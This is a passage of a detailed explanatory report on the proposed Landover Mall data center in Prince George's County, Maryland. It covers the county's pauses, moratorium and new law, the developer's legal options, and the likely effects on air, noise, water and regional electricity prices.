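| Reported November 2, 2026 | Fall 2026 law | Ended the project's exemption from further council approval | Sends it back to the council |

### The task force came before the petition

The council wanted the task force to study the risks, community benefits and revenue potential of data centers, according to the background in Prince George's County's *Executive Order No. 1* (2026). The council also asked for possible locations and approval procedures, so it evidently expected the county to accept some data centers. The task force's members included elected officials, environmental advocates and union representatives. They began work on May 14, 2025, and had until November 30 to report.

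Several news reports get the order of events wrong, or at least blur it. The Banner reported that the county commissioned the task force after residents "expressed outrage" about the Landover plan, and Inside Climate News gave a similar account. But the petition began two months after the council's resolution and drew few signatures before September.

The county's explanation fits the dates better. In a local news report reposted by ayeshanews925 (2025), *‘We have to set standards’*, county leaders traced the task force to the council's November 2024 decision to shelve a bill from Alsobrooks that would have sped up approvals. The Washington Informer attributed that decision to environmental concerns. Residents who objected to the bill therefore helped produce the task force, but they were fighting a countywide measure rather than the Landover plan.

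### The pauses of September 2025

The county moved quickly once the campaign grew. On September 12, two days after the rally in Largo, council members Blegay, Oriadha, Adams-Stafford and Thomas Dernoga announced a resolution to pause approvals until the task force reported (*Council Members Issue Joint Statement Supporting Temporary Pause of Data Centers*, 2025). On September 15, before the council could vote, Braveboy signed an executive order that held up permits until the end of the year. The council passed its resolution, CR-098-2025, by 8–0 the next day.

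Accounts of the resolution differ on whether it covered permits. Conduit Street's *Prince George’s Pauses Data Center Approvals Amid Policy Review* (2025) described a 180-day moratorium on both permits and subdivision plans. Adams-Stafford's message to constituents, which the council published in 2025 as *County Council Adopts a Resolution to Pause Permits for new Data Centers*, also began by mentioning building and grading permits. But her list of what the resolution did included only a six-month pause on preliminary plans, and she attributed the permit pause to Braveboy's order.

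Her list probably better reflects what the resolution did in practice, because the permitting department answers to the county executive. If so, the council's pause never applied to the project that had brought protesters to Largo. Adams-Stafford told constituents that the two measures followed "weeks of us standing together", which was fair, but Braveboy's order was the one that affected the Landover project.

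The council's pause was due to end after 180 days, around March 15, 2026, or earlier if the council passed new legislation. The council seems to have let it run out. From then until July, a developer with another site could probably have applied for a preliminary plan, but could not have gotten a permit.

### The 14 recommendations

The Prince George's County Data Center Task Force published its 462-page report on November 24, 2025. It made 14 recommendations, mostly about where data centers should go and how the county should review them. According to WTOP's *Report offers 14 recommendations to guide data centers in Prince George’s Co* (2025) and FOX 5 DC's *Prince George's County releases long-awaited report on data centers in area*, the task force wanted the county to:

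- require special exceptions, with public hearings, in place of approval by right;
- steer data centers toward industrial land, especially vacant or underused sites, and away from dense neighborhoods and environmentally sensitive areas;
- increase the minimum distance from homes from 300 to 400 feet, unless the design reduced the impact enough to justify 300;
- set stricter noise limits;
- demand studies of power, water, wastewater, stormwater and emergency response before approving a site;
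- press for a surcharge on very large electricity users;
- make developers sign community benefit agreements, which are contracts promising something to the people nearby.

The county might not be able to carry out all of this alone. According to an automated meeting summary on Citizen Portal, state agencies could have a role in deciding changes such as the surcharge.

In the report's opening letter, the Qualified Data Centers Task Force (2025) and its chair, Edward Burroughs, concluded that the benefits of data centers outweighed the harms. The task force did not recommend a ban, and it favored an easier process for very large projects on remote land. Some members thought the recommendations would discourage development. Wala Blegay, another member, disagreed and told WTOP that developers would meet the same opposition elsewhere.

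The Landover site matched the recommendations poorly. It was vacant, which counted in its favor, but it was surrounded by apartments. Blegay said there might be better places for data centers, "but definitely not in the middle of a residential community." She also said "we really don't want what happened in Landover to ever happen again." The recommendations had no legal force, and in late July 2026, eight months after the report came out, The Banner reported that the council had taken no action based on them.

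### The permit hold

Braveboy first ordered permitting staff to stop accepting, considering and processing applications until December 31, 2025. The hold was supposed to be short, but she extended it at least three times. Each time the stated purpose was to give the county time to consider the task force's work.

Braveboy did not sign Executive Order 1-2026 until January 23, more than three weeks after the first hold had ended. She described it as an extension from December 31 to April 30, but it took effect only when she signed it. A developer might have argued that staff had to accept an application in the first three weeks of January, but there is no sign that Lerner tried. Lerner also had not applied for permits in the 11 months between its final plat and the first hold, so it's hard to know how much the hold delayed the company.

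Nature Forward says the next extension, which ran to June 30, came in May. Prince George's County's *Executive Order No. 15-2026* (2026) followed, signed on June 29. Its title still referred to the task force's "forthcoming" recommendations, although the task force had published them seven months earlier. Braveboy's office had evidently reused the wording of the January order, including the explanation that the council needed more time to review the report.

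Nature Forward gives both September 20 and September 30 as the end of this last hold. September 30 is almost certainly right, because the Banner gave that date in July and all the earlier holds ended on the last day of a month. Nature Forward's timeline of the holds starts in January 2026, so it leaves out the first one, which Braveboy referred to in her January order.

### The two-year moratorium and the gap

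By June 2026 the council's chair was Krystal Oriadha, who wanted to ban data centers. She had succeeded Burroughs in December after a unanimous vote. She and Dernoga sponsored CR-066-2026, a resolution to pause data center applications for two years. Oriadha told Inside Climate News that two years "was what the council could agree on".

The council passed the two-year moratorium on Tuesday, July 7. Nature Forward also gives July 17, but The Banner and AFRO's *Prince George’s County Council passes two-year moratorium on data center development* (2026) both support the earlier date. Tim Adams cast the only vote against it, objecting to its length, and other members abstained. Alexander Austin of the county's Chamber of Commerce also told the council that two years was too long.

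The version on the council's agenda a week earlier would have applied to the Landover project. It covered preliminary plans and "the issuance of building or grading permits", according to Prince George's County Council's *Meeting* (2026). The resolution that passed covered preliminary plans and detailed site plans but not permits, according to Nature Forward. This matches the Banner's report that the resolution applied to the planning department and supplemented Braveboy's separate hold on permits.

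The council may have dropped permits because Braveboy had extended her own hold the same day the resolution was on the agenda. That would have left each branch of the county government in charge of its own staff. But the council's pause could last until July 2028, while Braveboy's would end in less than three months.

Later that month, Nature Forward explained what the moratorium meant for Landover. It stopped preliminary plans and detailed site plans, but Lerner already had a preliminary plan and was exempt from the detailed site plan. The company needed only permits. Once Braveboy's hold ended, it could apply for them and perhaps start building before the two-year moratorium was over.

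This had been true since September 2025, if the council's first pause also left out permits. It was easy to miss while Braveboy kept extending her hold, and most news coverage obscured it by describing the July vote simply as a halt to new data centers. That description was accurate for projects starting from scratch, but the $5 billion Landover Mall project was further along.

### The fall 2026 law

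On November 2, 2026, WCBM republished a 7News report that the council had "recently" closed the loophole in the 2021 law. According to the report, Lerner's project would have to return to the council for approval. The new law would also bring closer review of site plans and more opportunities for public comment on future projects. The report did not give the bill's number, vote or effective date.

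The law probably grew out of CB-019-2026, perhaps together with CB-020-2026. The council introduced both bills in March. According to Nature Forward, they would repeal the exemption from detailed site plans and make developers hold a neighborhood meeting before applying, which is close to how 7News described the new law. The law may instead have come from a bill based on the task force's recommendations, which Adams-Stafford told the council in July she was drafting, or the council could have combined several proposals.

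Repealing the exemption would mean that Lerner needed a detailed site plan. The Planning Board would hold a hearing on the plan, and the council could then review the board's decision but wouldn't have to vote on it. However, 7News reported that the project "must" return to the council. If that wording is exact, the council may have gone further and adopted something like the special exception that the task force recommended.

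If the law does require a detailed site plan, it also strengthens the July moratorium. The moratorium's pause on detailed site plans had little effect at first because nearly all data centers were exempt from needing them. Without the exemption, Lerner would need a plan that the planning department cannot consider until July 2028, unless the council lifts the moratorium sooner.

Lerner may have been able to apply for permits for a few weeks in October. The permit hold was due to end on September 30, and the new law was still recent news on November 2, so there would have been a gap unless Braveboy extended the hold again or the council acted before the end of September. No one has reported that Lerner applied.

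### What caused the county to act?

The timing in September 2025 is the best evidence for the campaign's influence. The council and the executive both acted within weeks of the petition's sudden growth and within six days of the Largo rally. The official reason, which Blegay also gave at the time, was that the task force had not finished. That was a sensible reason to wait, but it applied equally in May, when the task force began work and nobody paused anything.

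Oriadha gave the public some of the credit. She said in July 2026 that the community had "spoken loud and clear", and the description of her resolution cited "public concern". Braveboy's orders gave only administrative reasons. Politicians have an incentive to tell voters that they listened, and executive orders rarely mention protests, so neither is strong evidence of the campaign's influence, and the sequence of events is more convincing.

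The county also had a financial reason not to pause. The Daily Record (2026) reported that it faced a deficit that could reach $157 million over seven years, and Burroughs argued that the county needed more commercial tax revenue. Braveboy has also pointed to the money that data centers could bring in, according to WCBM's *Prince George’s County debates data center regulations amid moratorium, public opposition* (2026). She held up the permits anyway, probably in response to pressure.

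New officials made this easier. Braveboy and Adams-Stafford took office in mid-2025, so neither had to defend the 2021 law or the Planning Board's approval. Of the five council members who sponsored the September pause, only Dernoga had been on the council in 2021. The other four could blame their predecessors, as Oriadha did. Still, Braveboy and Adams-Stafford had been in office for most of the summer before the county paused anything. The change of officials helps explain why the campaign succeeded so fast, but not why the county acted that particular week.

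Dernoga's record shows how far opinion on the council moved. He sponsored the 2021 law, then the 2025 pause and the 2026 moratorium. Jolene Ivey's change is less clear. She had also backed the 2021 law, and as chair in November 2024 she told WTOP that the council would eventually need to pass a bill like Alsobrooks's. Ten months later no member opposed the pause, so Ivey either voted for it or did not vote. In spring 2026, opponents described her as deeply opposed to the Landover project, but in the same material they called her the council's chair, a post she no longer held. She had already wanted protection for electricity customers in 2024, so supporting a pause would not have been a complete reversal.

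The 2026 elections probably affected the timing of later decisions. In the spring, Braveboy extended the permit hold to June 30, a week after the June 23 primary, and opponents accused officials of putting off a decision until the voting was over. The council adopted the moratorium two weeks after the primary. Members may have been avoiding a vote that could anger either residents or the unions and businesses that wanted the construction work. If they had wanted the moratorium mainly as something to campaign on, they would have passed it earlier. Opposing data centers also did not guarantee a win. Imara Crooms, a local organizer who later testified against opening more land to them, lost a council race in the primary.

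Concern about electricity bills is the strongest competing explanation for the moratorium. Oriadha told Inside Climate News that county residents were already "paying higher rates" because of data centers in neighboring places, since the county shares a regional grid with Virginia. David Lapp, whose state office represents residential utility customers, said moratoriums were useful because regulators had not finished writing the rules to protect households. This argument applied across Maryland and did not depend on the plan for Landover Mall.

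Other counties acted on similar worries. By July 2026, Montgomery and Frederick counties had adopted six-month pauses, Washington County had adopted a one-year pause, and Baltimore County had also paused development. Prince George's might well have done the same even if Frazier McCollum had never started her petition. But it had first paused about nine months before the others, and its new moratorium was the longest in the state. The campaign and a council chair who wanted a ban are a good explanation for both differences.

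The council members who spoke in July gave different reasons. Blegay said she still had unanswered questions about water after serving on the task force. Sydney Harrison wanted a broader tax base but thought nobody yet understood how data centers would affect their neighbors over the next two decades. Opponents of data centers won even though the industry's supporters had also organized by then. A group in neon caps and "Face the Future" T-shirts told the council that critics exaggerated data centers' water use. Smith and Oriadha suggested that some of the group might be paid.

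The campaign did not come up with the idea for the fall 2026 law. The task force had described the site plan exemption in its report, and a bill to repeal it was before the council four months before Nature Forward publicized it. Other groups also wanted the change. Beth Landry of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, an environmental group, argued that Lerner should not be able to build under "old permitting standards". But concern about electricity bills could have led the council to tighten the rules only for future projects. The council instead applied the law to a plan the county had already approved, which meant addressing the Landover project specifically, and the campaign had spent more than a year making that project hard to ignore.

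## Can the data center still be built?

Lerner can still build the data center, but only if the County Council approves it. Construction probably could not start before 2029 unless the council ends its moratorium early. An NPR photo caption calls the empty land "the possible data center site", which is more accurate than the word "blocked" in NPR's account of the campaign.

No one has reported that Lerner has applied for a permit, withdrawn the project, sued the county or commented on the fall 2026 law. Lerner may just be waiting. The company has let the land sit mostly empty for 20 years, and its approvals cost little to keep. Withdrawing would only make the site less attractive to a buyer who wanted it for a data center.

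### What Lerner would have to do

1. Wait for the moratorium to end, which could take until July 2028.
2. Win approval under the fall 2026 law. This probably means a detailed site plan with a public hearing, followed by a review or a vote by the council.
3. Get grading and building permits from the county, and probably state permits for road access and stormwater.
4. Start building. Until there is visible construction on the site, the county can change the rules again.

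The Maryland Tech Council's chart gives 6 to 9 months for a site plan and 3 to 5 for permits. If Lerner applied in July 2028, it could break ground between April and September 2029. Nature Forward (2026) estimates about four months for the site plan, which would make the earliest date February 2029. Lerner told Brendel in 2024 that it expected to start in 2026 or 2027, so it would be about two years late even if every approval went smoothly. It would also need a tenant or a buyer, and a utility able to supply the power.

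According to WCBM, Adams-Stafford thinks the need for council approval could be a very difficult obstacle for Lerner. How difficult depends on what kind of approval the law requires. When the council reviews a site plan, it acts more like an appeals court than a legislature, and needs legal grounds to overturn the Planning Board. A special exception would give it more room to refuse. In either case, Lerner could appeal to the courts, so the council would need more than a large crowd at the hearing to justify a refusal. It would need evidence about noise, traffic or some other effect that the zoning code covers.

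### Has the 2024 approval expired?

A preliminary plan in Prince George's County normally lasts two years. On that schedule, the Landover plan would have expired in March 2026, but owners can ask for more time. In April 2025, the county Planning Board had on its agenda two plans from March 2023 that had expired in March 2025, one for a church and one for a 43-acre site in College Park. Both owners had requested extensions in the last days before the deadline, and staff recommended another year for the church and six months for College Park.

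The plan probably did not expire, because Lerner had already used it to get a final plat approved, which is what the time limit is meant to make an owner do. That approval came in October 2024, about seven months after the plan's. Once the plat is in the land records, the new lots exist and the owner has no reason to extend the plan, which would explain why no one has reported an extension. In July 2026, four months after the two-year mark, Nature Forward still treated the plan as valid.

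Lerner would need a new preliminary plan if it let the current one lapse, and the moratorium stops the planning department from considering those too. The same problem could come up if the council's review forced Lerner to redraw the lots.

But even a valid plan and plat only settle how Lerner may divide the land. They do not give Lerner a permanent right to put a data center there.

### Could Lerner claim a vested right?

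A vested right is a landowner's legal right to finish a project under the old rules after they change. In Maryland, an owner acquires one only by getting a valid permit and then making a substantial start on construction before the new law takes effect.

The leading case came from Prince George's County itself. Sunrise Development planned a twelve-story apartment building on ten wooded acres in Greenbelt, and the Planning Board approved its site plan in September 1989. That December, while the council was considering a rezoning, Sunrise got a permit for a single concrete footing to support one column of the entrance porch. Workers poured it the same day, covered it with plastic and straw, and left. The council rezoned the land for fewer apartments on May 1, 1990. By the end of May, Sunrise had spent about $2.15 million on the project, not counting the land.

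County inspectors looking for the footing that week could not find it without the site plan. Sunrise argued that the footing counted because an inspector with the right drawings could locate it. Judge Rodowsky (1993) rejected this argument for Maryland's highest court in *Prince George's Cnty. v. Sunrise Dev. Ltd. P'ship*. The work had to be recognizable to "a reasonable member of the public" as the start of a building that the old zoning allowed. He reasoned that neighbors should be able to tell whether an owner had started in time or was breaking the new law.

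The earlier cases that Rodowsky reviewed show how much work is enough to count as beginning construction. In one, a builder had lowered the ground by four to six feet in places, to about the level needed for a group of apartment buildings, and the court ruled that construction had not begun. In another, the builder of a nursing home had graded the land, poured reinforced concrete for the footings, and stored bathroom vanities on the site, which did count as beginning construction. Both cases were disputes over which creditors should be paid first, but the court had also applied the test to zoning.

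The case most similar to Landover's is a 1969 case about a shopping center in Prince George's County. The developer had spent heavily on plans and leases when the county began to require a special exception for part of its parking. Like Lerner, it faced a new approval requirement rather than a ban. The court ruled against the developer, which had not built anything.

A vested rights claim by Lerner would almost certainly fail. It would be weaker than Sunrise's, because Sunrise had an approved site plan, a permit and a small piece of concrete, and Lerner has none of these. Prince George's County DPIE's 2024 list of notable permits shows only a "Site Development Concept Approval" for the Landover project, while a business park in Upper Marlboro had four grading permits and three building permits. When NPR visited Landover in fall 2026, it found grass and weeds.

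This also reduces the importance of the possible gap in October 2026, when Lerner may have been free to apply for permits. The company would have had to get a permit and pour recognizable foundations before the new law took effect. The permits would normally have taken months, and grading alone might not have been enough.

Lerner could instead try to argue that it relied on the county's approval and that changing the rules now would be unfair, an argument known as zoning estoppel. *Maryland Reclamation Associates, Inc. v. Harford County, Maryland*, a 2010 Maryland court opinion, suggests that this would be difficult. A company had agreed to buy 68 acres for a rubble landfill, and it completed the purchase for $732,500 after the county added the site to its waste plan. Four days later, council members introduced a resolution to remove the site from the plan, and the next year the council required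 such landfills to have at least 100 acres. The state later issued a permit on the condition that the landfill met local zoning rules. The company fought the county for about 20 years and lost.

The court had never adopted zoning estoppel and did not adopt it in that case. Even under that doctrine, it explained, an owner would have to prove that it had relied on the government in good faith and substantially changed its position as a result. An owner who had reason to expect trouble could not prove good faith. Lerner built the mall more than 50 years ago, so it did not buy the land because of the 2024 approval. It could cite its planning costs, but it had ample warning after the first permit hold in September 2025.

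Lerner's lawyers might be interested in a lower court's ruling in the Harford County dispute. The court struck down a council resolution declaring that one site broke the law, because the council was applying its own laws to a single case. The general laws survived. Prince George's new law is less open to that challenge if it covers all data centers, as the report republished by WCBM suggests, even though the Landover project prompted it. Lerner could also seek compensation for the lost value of its land, but owners rarely win such claims when they can still build something else profitable.

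Challenging the moratorium itself would be harder in Maryland than in Virginia, where Lerner sold its earlier data center site. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV*, a July 2026 law firm note, explains that Maryland counties have home rule, a broad grant of power from the state. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which local governments have only the powers the state gives them. Loudoun County's attorney told its supervisors that moratoriums are generally illegal in Virginia, except in narrow circumstances such as a water crisis.

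### How could the moratorium end early?

The July 2026 moratorium lasts up to two years but ends sooner if the council passes comprehensive legislation on "the placement, construction, and operation of data center uses", according to Nature Forward.

Under this clause, even a strict law could end the moratorium. In July, Adams-Stafford was drafting a bill based on the task force's recommendations. The bill would probably make data centers harder to build in neighborhoods like Landover, but if the council passed it, developers could start submitting plans again. Someone who wants no data centers at all might therefore prefer that the council pass no new rules until 2028.

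The fall 2026 law probably did not trigger the clause. It changed how the county reviews data centers, but there is no sign that it set comprehensive rules for where they can go or how they must operate. Beth Landry, the environmental campaigner quoted in WCBM's story about the law, talked about what should happen "if and when a moratorium is lifted", and five days later NPR described data centers as paused. But in July The Banner described the clause more loosely, as applying once the council "enacts legislation to regulate such facilities", and a developer could argue that the new law meets that description.

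### Wanika Fisher's bill

Council member Wanika Fisher deliberately tried to use the clause. Her proposal would have allowed data centers on some land in the county's agricultural and residential zones, such as sites with high-voltage power lines, landfills, or land "officially designated as a Brownfield" (usually a former industrial site that may be polluted). It set minimum project sizes, increased the required distance between data centers and homes or places of worship, and required community benefit agreements. It also exempted data centers on more than 200 acres from detailed site plans.

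In July, planning staff advised the board to oppose the proposal. Heather Urwiller of the planning department said it did not define "brownfield", set no specific requirements for the benefit agreements, and was inconsistent with the task force's recommendations. She also thought it conflicted with the moratorium because it was "not a comprehensive piece of legislation". Dozens of residents asked the board to reject it. The only speaker in favor was Tom Clark, the political director of an electrical workers' union local. The board accepted the staff's analysis but voted unanimously to take no position.

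Fisher told The Banner that the moratorium applied only while the county had no data center regulations, and that her bill "actually puts in regulations and community standards." Urwiller had the better argument, because the clause calls for rules on placement, construction and operation across the county, and Fisher's bill mostly dealt with placement in two kinds of zone. But the council would be the first to decide whether a law was comprehensive enough, and six members could settle the matter by stating in a bill that it ended the moratorium.

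Fisher had introduced the bill by September 1, when WCBM described its prospects as uncertain. Council chair Krystal Oriadha opposed lifting the moratorium, and no one has reported a vote. Fisher was due to leave the council in December 2026, so the bill would probably need a new sponsor and have to start over.

Landover could not have used the bill's exemption. The site is less than half the required size and is in neither zone the bill covered. Passing the bill could still have helped Lerner. If the council had treated it as the comprehensive legislation the clause requires, the moratorium would have ended, and Lerner could have submitted a site plan about two years early.

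### The new council

The council elected in November 2026 takes office in December. It can change the moratorium and the fall 2026 law, and it could ban large data centers altogether. A ban could cover Landover too, because Lerner almost certainly has no vested right.

The old council never voted on the Landover project, and its members disagreed about data centers in general. Oriadha wanted a complete ban but evidently lacked the votes, since she called the two-year pause a compromise. Adams-Stafford told the council in July that she was fighting to keep hyperscale data centers out of residential areas, which rules out Landover but not every site in the county.

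The new members will face the same budget shortage. According to NPR, the county has lost a Six Flags amusement park and thousands of federal jobs, and the Commanders plan to move back to Washington. If the county's finances get worse, members may be more willing to accept data centers somewhere. Landover would be an awkward place to start because it is the one site most residents have heard of.

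### Could the state or federal government overrule the county?

Governor Wes Moore proposed regulations for data centers in September 2026 but did not call for a pause or a ban (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*). *Virginia, Maryland Tighten Data Center Rules as Scrutiny Intensifies* (Cornfield, 2026) describes the changes in the two states as limiting where big projects can go and adding reviews for large ones. These changes would mean more work for Lerner if they affected Landover at all.

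A 2026 bill in the Maryland General Assembly came closer to interfering with local decisions. As introduced, it would have required some local governments to adopt a plan for large data centers and zoning rules to carry it out, which might have made it harder for a county to ban them. Legislators passed only two data center bills that session, and this was probably not one of them. State Senator Katie Fry Hester told Inside Climate News in July that counties have authority over land and noise and can set tougher limits than the state.

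No state or federal measure reported so far would let Lerner build at Landover without the county's approval. President Trump has pushed back against the rejection of data centers with the phrase "Let Data Reign", according to a headline WCBM carried in September. His statement puts political pressure on local officials but does not change county zoning.

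## What would the data center have done to the neighborhood and to electricity bills?

People living near the mall site would probably have noticed the noise first, with a steady hum from the cooling equipment and a louder sound from the diesel generators during tests. The generators' exhaust would also have briefly added to local air pollution. The campus would have tended to raise electricity bills across a whole region rather than mainly in Landover. Its water use could have been anywhere from a tiny amount to about 5 percent of the local utility's supply. There is little evidence that nearby homes would have lost value.

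These estimates are rough because Lerner gave a maximum power draw of 820 MW but has not publicly specified a cooling method or how many generators it would use.

### Air

Data centers keep backup generators, usually diesel, for when the grid fails. Batteries run the computers while the generators start. Operators test the generators, typically for under an hour a month, with a longer test once a year. With 3 MW generators, a common size, Landover would have needed more than 270 to cover its full load, not counting spares.

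Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone on sunny days, and fine particles that get deep into the lungs. The NAACP's *People's Report* cites research linking the particles to heart disease, bronchitis and worse asthma. The campus's emissions would depend heavily on its engines. Federal rules let emergency generators emit about 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, while the cleanest modern ones emit about a tenth of that. If every generator ran at full load for 12 hours of tests a year, the campus would emit about 63 metric tons of nitrogen oxides with the dirtier engines and 7 with the cleaner ones. Running them all through a day-long blackout would emit twice as much as a year of tests.

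The best evidence from operating data centers comes from northern Virginia. The state's legislative audit commission reported in December 2024 that data centers' generators produced less than 4 percent of the region's nitrogen oxides and a far smaller share of its fine particles. The generators seldom ran, so they emitted a small fraction of what their permits allowed.

The NAACP is more worried about Virginia's air, which often blows toward Prince George's County. It points out that monitors in Loudoun County measured an annual average of 7.3 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter, "only" 1.7 below the federal limit of 9. But Loudoun has about 200 data centers and still meets the limit, so the figure is better evidence against the NAACP's argument than for it. Still, an annual average from a few monitors is very weak evidence of what someone in Landover would breathe on a balcony next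 to a row of generators on the morning of a test.

Distance matters more at Landover than at most sites because apartments, a park and a children's hospital are so close. The NAACP cites studies in which pollution stayed elevated 500 to 1,000 meters or more from its source, especially near busy roads. It recommends keeping data centers at least 1,000 meters from schools, daycares, churches and homes for the elderly, or 750 meters with dense planting in between. If the 87-acre Landover site were square, each side would be about 590 meters. However the buildings were arranged, they would be too close to a school or church across the street, so the recommendation would rule out a data center there and in most other built-up places.

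According to the NAACP, the county already has poor air. The American Lung Association gave the county an F for ozone in 2025, and it is one of three Maryland counties in the highest category for diesel particles. The NAACP is inconsistent about whether the county meets the federal ozone standard, saying in one place that it does not and in another that Maryland reached the standard in 2022. Maryland's days of excessive ozone fell from 60 in 2005 to 13 in 2024.

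The report's most alarming measurements come from Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI built the Colossus 1 data center in 2024. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide rose by 79 percent around the site and by 9 percent in Boxtown, a nearby Black neighborhood. Average levels rose by only 3 percent. These figures should not be applied to Landover as planned, because xAI was running about 35 gas turbines to power its computers, while backup diesels run for a few hours a year. They would become relevant if a Landover tenant could not get enough power from the grid and decided to generate its own.

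### The 2024 generator law

Until 2024, a Maryland data center with a large set of generators needed approval from the Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator. The commission used a process designed for power plants, with public hearings and evidence about environmental effects. In 2023, it refused to exempt a Frederick County campus that planned 168 diesel generators, and the developer pulled out.

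Legislators responded with SB 474, which ended the requirement that the commission approve data centers' backup generators. Developers still need air quality permits from the Maryland Department of the Environment, so Nature Forward's timeline overstates the change when it calls the law a repeal of the generator regulations. Those permits mostly deal with one facility at a time, and the NAACP objects that this misses the combined effect of several data centers, highways and industrial plants on the same neighborhood.

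Governor Wes Moore signed SB 474 in May 2024, two months after the Planning Board approved the Landover plan. The county had already exempted the project from a site plan hearing, and the new law removed the other proceeding in which neighbors could have questioned Lerner about its generators.

The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former Environmental Protection Agency staff, warns that federal actions are also letting on-site generators at data centers release dangerous emissions with less oversight (Freedman, 2026, *Data center backup power contributes to health risks*). If generators start running to relieve the grid on hot afternoons, when ozone forms, as well as in blackouts, the low emissions measured in Virginia will be a poor guide to what generators would emit.

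### Noise

Most of a data center's noise comes from the fans and chillers that remove heat. It is rarely loud enough to damage hearing, but it is constant, and much of it is low-frequency, so it passes through walls and windows more easily than higher-pitched sound. Virginia's audit commission found that about a third of the state's data centers were near residential areas. The commission called data centers largely incompatible with housing, although their noise usually stayed within local limits.

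A data center can meet a noise limit and still keep people awake because the usual scale for measuring sound, A-weighted decibels, gives little weight to low frequencies. Maryland limits noise at a home to 65 decibels by day and 55 at night, and both limits are 5 decibels lower if the noise has a prominent tone. The NAACP wants the county to add separate limits for low frequencies and continuous monitoring by an outside party.

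Moving the buildings a little farther from homes would reduce the noise only slightly. Sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the task force's proposal to raise the minimum distance from 300 to 400 feet would make the campus about 2.5 decibels quieter, which most people would barely notice. Walls, sound-damping covers and quieter fans can do more. In Chandler, Arizona, the data center company CyrusOne spent about $2 million on such measures after years of complaints from neighbors.

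Traffic on the Capital Beltway would cover some of the hum at Landover during the day, but less at night, when traffic is lighter and the fans would still be running. The buildings would have to be several stories tall to fit the planned floor area on the site. If the cooling equipment were on the roofs, a wall along the property line would block little of the noise for people in upper-floor apartments.

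Generator tests are much louder but easier to control. The county could forbid them at night and in the early morning, as the NAACP proposes. The task force also recommended regulating the tests, which is one of the few points on which it and the NAACP agree.

### Water

How much water a data center uses depends mostly on its cooling system. In an evaporative system, warm water from the building flows through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. The operator has to replace that water and periodically flush out the rest, because salts build up in it. This discharge, called blowdown, goes to a treatment plant along with the chemicals that protect the pipes. A closed system with air-cooled chillers recirculates the same liquid and uses almost no water after the first filling. However, it needs more electricity and more fans, so using less water might mean more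 noise for neighbors.

The NAACP estimates that a medium-sized data center uses about 300,000 gallons of water a day and a large one as much as 5 million. The second figure is plausible for Landover, but only with evaporative cooling. Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes about a liter and a half of water, so running at 820 MW around the clock would take roughly 7.7 million gallons a day, not counting water drained to limit mineral buildup. Actual use would be lower, because the campus would not always run at full power and could cool with outside air in cold weather.

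WSSC Water, the utility that would probably serve the site, supplies about 160 million gallons a day to 1.9 million people in Prince George's and Montgomery counties. A campus using evaporative cooling would add about 5 percent to that demand at full load. That is a lot for one customer, but it would not cause shortages on an ordinary day.

The data center's water use would be harder to manage during a drought, because WSSC Water draws from the Potomac and Patuxent rivers, and cooling towers need the most water in summer, when rivers are usually low. The NAACP points out that a golf course can stop watering its grass in an emergency, but a data center cannot easily stop cooling its computers. The county could address this by requiring closed-loop cooling or a drought plan in a permit, if it knew which cooling system the developer intended to use.

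The industry's defenders are right that critics exaggerate the water use of a typical data center. Virginia's audit commission found that most data centers there used no more water than a large office building, while a few used far more. That finding doesn't show which group Landover would have belonged to. A crowded site favors evaporative cooling, since towers remove more heat per square foot than air-cooled chillers, but many companies now avoid it because of the opposition it attracts.

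The NAACP also warns about runoff, the weakest of its report's objections to this site. The site drains into Lower Beaverdam Creek and then the Anacostia River, which the government lists as polluted. The plan included a pond and underground tanks to hold stormwater. The NAACP still expects more runoff than before development, but the fair comparison is with the old mall and its parking lots, which already covered most of the land. New buildings that met current standards might reduce the pollution in the creek.

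### Electricity bills

The Landover campus would have drawn its power from a grid run by PJM Interconnection, which serves Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, including Maryland and Virginia. A large new customer raises costs on this grid in three main ways.

One way a data center can raise electricity bills is by raising the price of energy itself. PJM, the regional grid operator, uses the cheapest power plants first, then adds more expensive ones until there is enough electricity. The last plant needed largely sets the price for all of them, so when demand rises, a more expensive plant sets the price more often.

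The second is through capacity, which is a power plant's promise to be available in a future year. PJM buys these promises at auction, based on a forecast of the highest demand, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. Because every plant receives the same price, a data center can raise what households pay even if they use no more electricity. Capacity prices for most of the region rose more than tenfold over four auctions.

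| Auction held | For the year beginning | Price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | June 2024 | $28.92 |
| July 2024 | June 2025 | $269.92 |
| July 2025 | June 2026 | $329.17 |
| December 2025 | June 2027 | $333.44 |

A home that draws 2.5 kilowatts when demand on the grid peaks would pay about $304 a year for its share of capacity at the December 2025 price, and about $26 at the lowest price in the table. Marylanders paid somewhat more than that lowest price in 2024, because parts of the state had higher prices. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion total in the December 2025 auction to data centers, including some not yet built.

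The third cost is transmission. The NAACP reports that PJM advanced almost $12 billion in new transmission projects in 2024 and 2025, mainly because of data centers, and that Maryland customers will pay more than $1.3 billion of that. *Maryland Lawmakers Urge Federal Regulators to Stop Shifting Data Center Costs* (Brown, 2026) gives a newer figure of $1.6 billion, or about $260 for each Maryland resident, although businesses would pay part of it. Maryland lawmakers complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which has the final say over how PJM divides such costs.

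### Why a county ban would protect bills only partly

Most of the increase in electricity prices from data centers has little to do with how close they are to homes, although the NAACP writes that data centers near homes drive up "local utility prices". A family in Landover pays for the growth of data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, through the same PJM auctions and some of the same transmission projects as it would for a data center nearby. If Lerner's tenant went to Virginia instead, it would add about as much demand to the shared grid as it would have in Maryland.

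The 820 MW Landover campus would also have added only about half a percent to PJM's peak demand of around 156,000 MW. The December 2025 auction fell about 6,600 MW short of PJM's target, and the price reached a cap that PJM had agreed to after earlier increases. Because of the cap, adding Landover to that auction would have made the shortage about an eighth worse without raising the price. Removing it would not have lowered the price either, so there is no reason to expect bills to fall because the county stopped the project.

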